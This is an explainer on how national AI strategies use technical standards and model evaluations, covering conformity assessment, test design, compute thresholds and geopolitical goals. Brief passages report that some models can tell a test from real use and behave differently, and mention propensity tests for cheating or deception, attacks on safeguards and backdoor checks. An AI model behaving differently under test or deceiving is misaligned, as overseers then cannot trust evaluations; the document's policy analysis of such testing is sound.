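# Standards-Setting and Evaluations in National AI Strategies

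## What technical standards and model evaluations are

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence, together with the laws, orders and budgets that carry it out. Governments use these strategies to pursue security, economic growth, public trust and influence abroad. Two of their tools are technical standards and model evaluations. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, manage or measure something. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards.

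China's July 2017 plan, available in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is a good example of a national AI strategy. It covers industry targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, research projects, funding, workforce training and the responsibilities of each ministry. Technical standards and security evaluation each have their own heading. Other governments spread the same material over several documents. The White House, for instance, published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 alongside three executive orders. Strategies are now common well beyond rich countries. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of those adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That count covers published strategies, so it is evidence of what governments intend, but not much evidence of what they have done.

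### Standards

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, formally define a standard as a consensus document that sets out rules, guidance or specifications for repeated use and has the approval of a recognised organisation. The definition comes from their joint vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2004), which they reconfirmed in February 2026, and it does not require anyone to follow a standard.

Standards differ in what they apply to, and people often blur the differences when they talk about AI.

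- A **product standard** contains requirements for the thing itself, such as the size of a plug's pins or the events that a piece of software must log.
- A **management-system standard** contains requirements for an organisation: who signs off on risks, what records staff keep, how often managers review them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the one for AI. A company can meet it in full and still release a bad model, because its requirements concern the company's procedures.
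- A **test-method standard** contains a procedure for measuring something, often with no pass mark at all.

A standard test method can be useful without a regulator setting a minimum score, as tests for rescue robots show. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, developed standard tests and metrics for emergency-response robots. According to NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the federal plan for AI standards, buyers use the tests to compare and choose robots, and developers use them to learn where their robots fall short.

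A voluntary standard starts to bind a firm, with no change to its text, when someone with power over the firm refers to it. Legislators can write the standard into a regulation. The EU takes a gentler approach with harmonised standards. A firm that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, while a firm that takes another route has to prove from scratch that it complies. A government can also cite a standard in its purchasing rules, which NIST lists among the usual federal roles, and a private customer can put the same requirement in a contract.

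The bodies that matter most for AI are these:

- **ISO and IEC**, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, work through national members and share a joint committee for information technology.
- **ITU**, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.
- **CEN and CENELEC** write European standards, including harmonised ones.
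- **IEEE** is an international association of engineers with its own standards arm.
- **ANSI**, the American National Standards Institute, is a private organisation that coordinates standards work in the United States.
- **SAC**, the Standardization Administration of China, is a state body. It issued China's 2020 guidelines for a national system of AI standards together with the internet regulator and other government departments, as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), an English translation, records.

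NIST is not on the list because it mostly supplies research, test methods and staff to other organizations' standards committees. It also has no regulatory powers.

### Checking that someone meets a standard

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, person or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it. IAF's *What is conformity assessment?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, lists testing, inspection and certification among its activities. In a test, a laboratory measures a property of the product. In an audit, an assessor reviews an organisation's records and practices, a method well suited to checking management systems. Certification is a formal statement by an outside party that the requirements are met. In accreditation, an independent body examines the laboratory or certifier and declares it competent.

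The value of a check depends partly on who does it. According to a table in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the maker, the customer or an outsider may test a product, but only an outsider may certify it. A developer that publishes its own test scores has therefore done a first-party test, not a certification, however good the work.

PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of training slides from an accreditation body, points out that when a customer wants a pass or fail result, the laboratory must apply a decision rule that allows for measurement uncertainty. Writers of AI policy could borrow this rule, since a score just under the threshold might be due to chance.

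### Evaluations

The simplest evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to a model, plus a way of scoring the answers. Evaluations assess three kinds of things, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a server and write code that exploits it. A model given a clumsy prompt or too little computing time will look weaker than it is, so testers have to work to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. Evaluations of behaviour, or propensity, measure how often a model cheats or deceives when an ordinary office task gives it the chance. Testers evaluate safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and other barriers that developers add to stop misuse, by attacking them.

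The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body for testing advanced AI, covers evaluations of capabilities useful to attackers, the strength of safeguards, and "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of human control. It also covers effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, which call for testing both before and after release. Human uplift studies, a related method, compare how well people do a task with AI help and with another tool, such as an internet search.

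### Why each needs the other

If a model solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time on any one attempt, a tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of 30%. A tester who allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only the scores would think they described different models.

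*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists many such choices besides the number of attempts: how much reasoning the model may do, which company's servers it runs on, whether its safeguards are on, and who or what grades the answers. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It advises scoring all models in a comparison identically but being more flexible about prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The statistical method is also a choice. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, showed that an explicit statistical model of benchmark results quantifies uncertainty differently from the simpler methods in use.

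So test results are comparable only where testers have agreed on a method, which is what a test-method standard sets out. AI had no such standard in 2023, when the UK government complained that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, warns that without well-designed tests, governments may end up relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. Progress since then has been narrow. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Network's document followed in July and covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out propensity tests, attacks on safeguards and uplift studies, arguably the tests that matter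 most to a security ministry.

Standards also depend on evaluations, because a requirement has no practical force if nobody can test whether it is met. NIST quotes an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in which a law may require transparency from software that informs judges' decisions, but no one can say objectively whether a system complies until someone defines algorithmic transparency and a way to measure it. In a 2019 survey, NIST found published standards in eight of nine technical areas of AI. The exception was trustworthiness, which includes safety, security and explainability.

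Governments should not necessarily rush to fill such gaps. NIST also warned that setting a standard before people understand the technology can lock in a poor method, but that if it is set too late, the market may already have committed to something else. Even the vocabulary is not settled. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was asking the public how to define "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

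### From a policy wish to a test

Suppose a government decides that "the model must not give real help with cyberattacks". Any such rule has to go through the steps below, though the numbers are invented.

Officials first have to turn the sentence into something measurable. They need to specify who is being helped and compared with what, since a search engine also helps attackers. They might settle on the criterion that the model, with its safeguards on and testers trying to get round them, completes fewer than 5% of a set of intrusion tasks that a novice with a search engine cannot manage.

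Security experts write 300 tasks and keep them secret, because a model that had seen them in training would get a distorted score. The testers use 240 to practise their methods of attack and hold back 60 for the final run. The International Network recommends roughly this split for capability tests, and the same reasoning applies here, since tuning the methods on the tasks used for the final score would make that score misleading. The testers should also run the tasks with the safeguards off, to check whether a model passes the rule only because it can't do the tasks. If so, its successor may be able to do them.

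The pass mark has to allow for chance. If the model completes one of the 60 tasks, its observed rate is 1.7%, but a model whose true rate was exactly 5% would complete one task or none about 19% of the time. It would complete none about 4.6% of the time. So if officials want 95% confidence that the true rate is under 5%, the model has to complete none of the 60 tasks. If that seems too strict, they must use more tasks. All this assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, which favors the model because real attackers look for weak spots.

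The developer, an outside laboratory or a government institute can test a model. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside laboratory is more independent but may lack the expertise. There is a case for a government institute to run national security evaluations, and the UK government argued that only governments can run them because they require very sensitive knowledge.

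The result of an evaluation can have different consequences. The mildest option is to publish it. A stronger one is to require in government contracts that the supplier pass the test before an agency buys the model, and again whenever it changes the model substantially. A legislature could also forbid release until the developer has fixed the problem. The test is the same in each case, but stronger consequences raise the stakes and give the developer more reason to dispute the method. The UK institute started at the mild end. In its founding paper, the institute said it would not declare any system "safe" and would leave decisions about release to others.

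Some doubt remains after all four steps. The task set is a proxy for real attacks, and only an uplift study would show directly whether people attack better with the model's help. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also reports an international expert panel's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently. A pass is useful evidence about the model under test conditions, but it is less than the original sentence required.

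### Origins

Governments were testing AI software before any of them had an AI strategy. NIST began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*. Standards and tests entered national AI plans after 2016. China's 2017 plan set 2020 as the date for initial AI technology standards and 2025 for the ability to assess and control AI security. It also encouraged Chinese firms to lead international standards work, partly to help sell their products abroad. In February 2019, a US executive order told federal agencies to protect the country's lead in AI. That August, NIST delivered the standards plan the order had asked for, built around private-sector standards that agencies help to write and then use. Frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, became a major focus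 at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which called for evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. A smaller group without China went further in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing new models before and after release, and planned to work towards shared test methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced plans that week for an American institute at NIST.

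## What governments want from standards and evaluations

Governments want standards and evaluations to serve five goals: national security, competitiveness and exports, trust and adoption at home, influence over other countries' rules, and independence from foreign suppliers. Their strategies seldom rank these goals, but the ranking matters to anyone designing a test, because a test that suits a security ministry may be useless to a hospital choosing software.

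### The main strategy documents

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains over 90 federal policy actions, according to *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026). They are recommendations to agencies, often with a named lead but almost never with a deadline. The tasks under the plan's "AI evaluations ecosystem" heading are modest (text reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST is to publish guidelines so that agencies can test AI systems for their own purposes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US evaluation institute inside NIST, is to hold meetings on methods at least twice a year. Regulators should "explore" over time how evaluations could help them apply existing law. The plan's more ambitious commitments on tests and standards appear under adoption, free speech, data centres and diplomacy.

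Matt Clifford, an adviser, wrote Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the technology secretary's request. Its 50 recommendations include expanding the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), supporting firms that check AI systems, and writing quality standards into government contracts. Ministers counted 38 of the 50 as met in DSIT's progress report, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

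The stated aim of the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is to make the EU a global leader in AI. Standards have a supporting role because the EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The European Commission publishes its AI Continent Action Plan*, the Commission promised to set up a service desk to advise firms on the Act and to work on standards that would make compliance easier and reduce uncertainty.

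China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the United States released its own plan. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* compares the two and lists 13 recommendations in the Chinese plan, including a unified system of standards for computing power, joint standards for energy and water efficiency, and a "widely recognized safety governance framework". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* notes that the Chinese plan is less specific than the American one.

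The contrast commentators draw between a combative American plan and a cooperative Chinese one comes partly from comparing different kinds of document. Beijing wrote its plan for other governments, while the White House's plan also covers domestic policy. At home, China requires developers to register a model with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before release, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026).

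| Goal | Country | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| National security | United States | CAISI tests of frontier models, in partnership with developers; new standards for high-security data centres |
| National security | United Kingdom | UK AISI tests; extra money in 2026 for testing and technical standards |
| National security | China | Security assessment before a model's release |
| Competitiveness and exports | United States | Export packages that combine hardware, models, software and standards |
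| Competitiveness and exports | United Kingdom | Fund and professional qualifications for firms that check AI systems |
| Trust and adoption | United States | National standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture |
| Trust and adoption | United Kingdom | Government-backed assurance tools; quality terms in public contracts |
| Trust and adoption | European Union | AI Act, with standards and a service desk to help firms comply |
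| Influence over foreign rules | United States | Advocacy in standards bodies and other international forums |
| Influence over foreign rules | United Kingdom | UK AISI's expertise and its chairing of the International Network |
| Influence over foreign rules | China | Shared standards and norms, through the UN and bodies such as the ITU |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | United States | Tests of rivals' models for backdoors and foreign influence |
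| Independence from foreign suppliers | United Kingdom | UK AISI as one of the strengths that give Britain leverage |

### National security

The White House's case for testing frontier models starts from the premise that American models are the most capable. Dangerous capabilities that testers find in them would then show what hostile governments will soon have, and the country could prepare. This requires developers to hand over models early, testers to draw out the models' real abilities, the warning to come well before a rival catches up, and somebody to act on it.

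Decent evidence supports the early steps. In May 2026, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The later steps are harder to judge. CAISI credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but its announcement contains no examples. The warning also becomes less useful as the American lead shrinks. If a rival can match an American model in three months, the government has at most three months to prepare.

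Britain is paying for the same sort of warning. DSIT reported in January 2026 that UK AISI had £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review and over 100 researchers, and had tested 30 frontier models. The government promised another £120 million that October, partly to develop technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These figures measure effort, and a government could reach all of them with tests that predict nothing. Comparing test results with what models later did in the world would be more informative. Britain may be able to start doing so, since ministers are looking at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They have yet to settle the details.

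### Trust and adoption at home

The British government has set out its reasoning on trust most fully, in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "Assurance" here means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The government assumes that an independent firm's check gives buyers confidence, which leads more organisations to adopt AI, which in turn makes the economy grow.

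Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads X-rays. An outside check will lead to a purchase only if the hospital was holding back because it doubted the software, rather than because it had an old computer system or a tight budget. The check must also be good, the hospital must be able to tell that it is good, and the check must cost less than the software is likely to save.

There is little evidence that assurance increases AI adoption. DSIT drew on an economic analysis of the assurance market and on roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance firms. These sources can show that people in the industry expect assurance to help, but not that it leads buyers to adopt more AI. DSIT valued the assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and projected that it would grow about 30% a year to over £18.8 billion by 2035, but only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".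 The forecast therefore depends partly on adoption increasing demand for assurance, whereas the policy argument is that assurance increases adoption. Both could be true, but growth in the assurance market would not then be proof that assurance increases adoption.

There are signs of demand for assurance from buyers. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that purchasing teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual duty. If this is right, assurance is becoming a condition of doing business, which can spread its use whether or not anyone feels more confident. TechUK has an interest in the matter because it leads the industry advisory group of the government's assurance consortium.

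DSIT called the quality of what assurance firms sell "currently unclear" and said that none of the existing certificates of competence came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. An outside check with a bad metric is arguably worse than no check, because it gives the buyer a reason to stop looking for problems.

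Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the expense. An AI developer might replace its model before such a process finished. Certifying a method of checking AI could also suggest a consensus among experts that doesn't exist. DSIT therefore decided to begin with the people who do the checking, working towards a code of ethics, a list of required skills and eventually a professional certificate.

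Adoption can rise without much help from this market. A third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, are now AI-assisted, and DSIT credits the AI Diagnostic Fund, which paid £21 million to twelve imaging networks. Money and central purchasing evidently contributed a lot to this adoption. Safety checks on medical devices may also have helped, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

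The White House's diagnosis is similar to Britain's. In the Action Plan, it identified slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck, and listed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards among the causes. It asked NIST to bring together businesses, researchers and agencies to develop national standards in fields such as healthcare, and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in those fields. The productivity measurements may be more useful than the standards, because some of what officials call distrust could be a sensible guess that the tools don't yet save enough work. Measuring productivity would help distinguish the two.

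The European Commission expects the AI Act to raise citizens' trust and give investors and entrepreneurs the legal certainty to expand, according to *Commission sets course for Europe's AI leadership* (2025). But legal certainty requires standards detailed enough for a firm to know whether it complies, and trust presumably requires enforcement. *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, described the Commission's commitment to enforcing the Act as uncertain. Firms gain little from spending money on compliance if their rivals can ignore the law without penalty.

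### Competitiveness and exports

The White House wrote in the introduction to its plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (reprinted with comments by the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy*, 2025). On this view, standards follow from market share. Foreign customers buy American chips, models and software, build their own products on them, and end up adopting American practices whatever any committee decides. Those customers are then easier to sell to again, because switching to another supplier would mean rebuilding their products.

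The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for the United States to drive adoption of AI systems, computing hardware and standards "throughout the world". To that end, the Commerce Department is to assemble export packages of hardware, models, software and standards for countries willing to join an American alliance, on terms that meet US-approved security requirements. The White House also wants to encourage models that anyone can download and modify, partly because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

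Under China's 2017 plan, Chinese firms would first lead international standards work, and sales abroad would follow. A government that believes the American version, in which exports lead to influence over standards, should subsidise exports and need not worry much about committee seats. One that believes the Chinese version should pay engineers to attend meetings. The American plan seems to reflect both beliefs, and officials who hold both have to decide how to divide spending between exports and standards work.

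Whether standards raise exports depends a good deal on whose standards they are. An exporter needs only one test if two countries accept the same one, but has to pay for two if each country insists on its own. In that case, the national standard protects firms at home more than it helps them abroad. Big exporters also write many standards, but this doesn't show that the standards led to the exports, since success in a market gives firms both the money and the motive to sit on standards committees. To show that the standards came first, a researcher would need something like a change in one country's standards that was unrelated to how well its exports were already doing.

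In its AI assurance roadmap, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) suggests that certifying methods of checking AI against global technical standards could give British assurance firms better access to foreign markets. This is plausible, because a customer abroad is more likely to accept a report that follows a familiar method. But the standards have to exist first, and DSIT says that many are new and not yet widely used.

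### Influence over foreign rules

The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU, the OECD and the UN. The White House complained of burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to argue in these bodies for approaches that favour innovation and "reflect American values".

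Beijing has a practical reason to care about technical bodies. Kyunghyang Shinmun explains that standards from bodies such as the ITU have real effect, whereas governments would struggle to agree on a binding UN treaty on AI and might not obey one. China also presents itself as a champion of developing countries. Its plan includes helping them design, use and govern AI, and building a global system of AI governance through the UN. Many of these countries will choose suppliers and write their first AI rules in the next few years, so the offer could win China a lot of goodwill.

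In July 2026 the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, told the meeting that the idea of AI for good should run through the whole process of developing standards. The United States sent no influential minister, which looks bad for a government that wants to push back against China in such forums. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, however, because experts on committees do most of the work on standards. A better measure of influence is whose proposals end up in the published texts. Tech Policy Press, an American site quoted by Kyunghyang Shinmun, complains that experts settle these matters among themselves and leave civil society out.

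Britain hopes to gain influence by being good at testing. In his 2025 plan, Clifford called UK AISI's success "a significant and growing source of international influence". Ministers have since argued that the institute is shaping global standards by chairing the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This claim has some merit, because the Network's guidance on automated tests gives its members a common reference on method. But nobody has to follow the guidance, and a shared method gives governments little guidance on what to do with the results. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has also promised to work with "middle power nations" on international standards for deploying AI (Chandler, 2026, *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*).

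### Independence from foreign suppliers

"Sovereignty" appears often in these strategies but rarely means self-sufficiency. In a speech reported in DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Kendall defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and becoming more resilient in the areas that matter most. She noted that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, and she wanted Britain to become so useful in a few areas that other countries would not risk cutting it off. She counted UK AISI among the country's strengths, and DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) extends the approach to chips and advanced materials. For the EU, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described AI as central to making Europe "more competitive, secure, and technologically sovereign", as Finance Connect's *European Commission unveils AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) reported.

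Governments that want independence can use evaluations to learn what they depend on, though evaluations can't supply a replacement. The American plan assigns CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in rivals' AI systems, and to track how widely Americans use those systems. Chinese state media have warned of a backdoor risk in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. A documented backdoor and an unsupported warning can have the same effect on sales, since both push buyers towards domestic suppliers. This is a good reason to ask for the method and evidence whenever a government announces that a rival's model is unsafe.

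The British package of October 2026 shows how hard it is to become independent of foreign technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the package includes an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### Where the goals collide

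In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that cut a proposed 90-day pre-release review of models to 30 days, after Silicon Valley warned that a long review would hurt American firms. China's assessment usually takes one to three months, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports, so on paper the two timelines are closer than the rhetoric suggests. The bigger difference is that Chinese developers have to pass the assessment, while the American testing framework is voluntary.

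Britain has given its regulators an incentive to act quickly. Clifford recommended that each regulator report annually on how it had enabled AI-driven growth, using measures such as the time it takes to make licensing decisions. The government has since told regulators to publish plans and report yearly. A regulator that licenses a product a month sooner will look better on that measure, but no measure will show the harms it prevented. Ministers who want safety as well as speed need to measure those harms too.

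Building trust at home requires showing buyers the results of evaluations, but security often requires withholding them, because a detailed report on how a model helped with an attack could help an attacker. CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified settings, which is reasonable for the most sensitive work. Keeping the rules themselves from the public is harder to defend. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A government can withhold dangerous details and still publish which risks it tests for, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

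Commercial secrecy also complicates procurement. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Edwards notes that it also advised them not to force vendors to disclose model weights and other sensitive technical information. An agency therefore has to judge neutrality mostly from a model's answers and what the vendor chooses to reveal.

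The Trump administration restricted foreigners' use of Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, on national security grounds, then relaxed the limits after critics warned that American companies could lose influence abroad. Both decisions fit the Action Plan, which has no rule for choosing between keeping dangerous capabilities at home and spreading American AI as widely as possible.

**Scientific independence and political aims.** The Action Plan instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Testing for censorship is reasonable, but the results will persuade other countries only if they believe the testers would also publish an unwelcome finding about an American model. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that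 officials at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, had been reporting informally to a White House office at its request, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This arrangement can speed up decisions in an emergency, but it gives foreign governments an easy excuse to dismiss the centre's work.

UK AISI's influence comes from testing the best models, most of which belong to American companies. Clifford recognised this when he advised that any new law on frontier models should preserve the "trust and collaboration" the institute had built up. Strict regulation may lead developers to share less than the law requires, while light regulation meant to keep them cooperative will leave Britain well informed about risks it has little power to reduce.

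## Deciding which models and which risks count

A government that wants to test frontier models has to specify which models those are. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark". In ordinary use, the line shifts whenever a developer releases a better model, so a company planning next year's model can't tell from the term whether a law will cover it. Lawmakers have therefore looked for measurable criteria: the computing power used in training, the model's score on a test of ability, and the developer's revenue. They also need a list of specific dangers, because nobody can test for danger in general.

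### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German guide to the EU rules, warns that people often confuse this total with operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, and that even official documents contain the mistake.

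Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each piece of text. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

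Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ that California and South Korea use. The model would therefore trigger extra duties in the EU but none of the frontier duties in the other two jurisdictions.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its "active" parameters, for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Calculating with all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model over the threshold.

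| Where | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Other conditions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations | In force | The Commission can also designate models below the line | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations | In force since 22 January 2026 | The model must also be state of the art | The government, by decree |
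| United States, 2023 order | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Lower line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | – |
| United States, 2026 order | Classified score on cyber tests | Voluntary; criteria unpublished | – | National security agencies |

Britain has no threshold in law. UK AISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must assess the risks, test the model by attacking it, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can place the same duties on the provider of a model below this threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

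The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But California's legislature still put the figure in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and South Korea's science ministry cited it when choosing its own.

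Compute appeals to lawmakers for practical reasons. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that it is measurable, known to the developer before training starts, and tied to expensive hardware. A company can therefore work out its legal duties before it spends the money. Outsiders have a harder time determining a model's compute because leading developers seldom publish their totals. In September 2025, South Korea's ministry said that no model in the world yet met its compute threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily, a claim that few people outside the companies could have checked. Critics cited the high threshold as evidence that the law was meant to be limited. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents it as one of several choices that reduced the law's reach.

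A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. JD Supra, a legal news service, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU already has this problem because its threshold is lower, at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had not committed to a change.

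Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to monitor the newest models, whose abilities are not yet known, the threshold has to rise as the technology advances. If the aim is to control a certain level of danger, raising it is a mistake, because a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is just as useful to an attacker after the threshold rises to 10²⁶. Better defences might justify the change, but someone would have to show that they had improved.

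### What compute misses

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a more capable one (the teacher). A student with a tenth of the parameters of the 200-billion-parameter model above, trained on a tenth as much text, would use a hundredth of the compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. That is far below every threshold for frontier models, however much the student has learned from its teacher. A student is usually weaker than its teacher overall, but it may be at least as good at the task a security ministry worries about. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

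**Better algorithms** have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. DeepSeek-V3 was trained efficiently, with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek reported scores close to those of leading American models of the time.

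**Computation during use** is not part of the formula. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Writing 10 million tokens of reasoning and attempts at a hard problem therefore takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. This extra computation may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, yet it is less than a millionth of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Adding it to the legal total would not help, because the total would barely change.

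De Mooy adds that further training after the main run can change what a model does with very little additional compute, and that a developer can structure its work to stay under a threshold. She would keep compute as an administrative screen and add tests for dangerous abilities, checks for major changes after training, and attention to how the developer releases the model and how many people use it.

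This seems right, with one qualification. A screen that catches too many models does limited harm if the next step is only a test, because a harmless model can pass and avoid further requirements. But distillation, better algorithms and longer reasoning all produce models that a compute screen wrongly lets through, and later tests won't catch them because nobody sends them for testing. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold partly addresses this, provided the Commission has staff who notice such models. Unhelpfully, the Commission put work on the criteria for systemic risk among the things to postpone in 2026.

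### The size of the developer

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the revenue threshold focuses compliance work on the largest companies. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which is a slower way to keep up with the technology than regulation.

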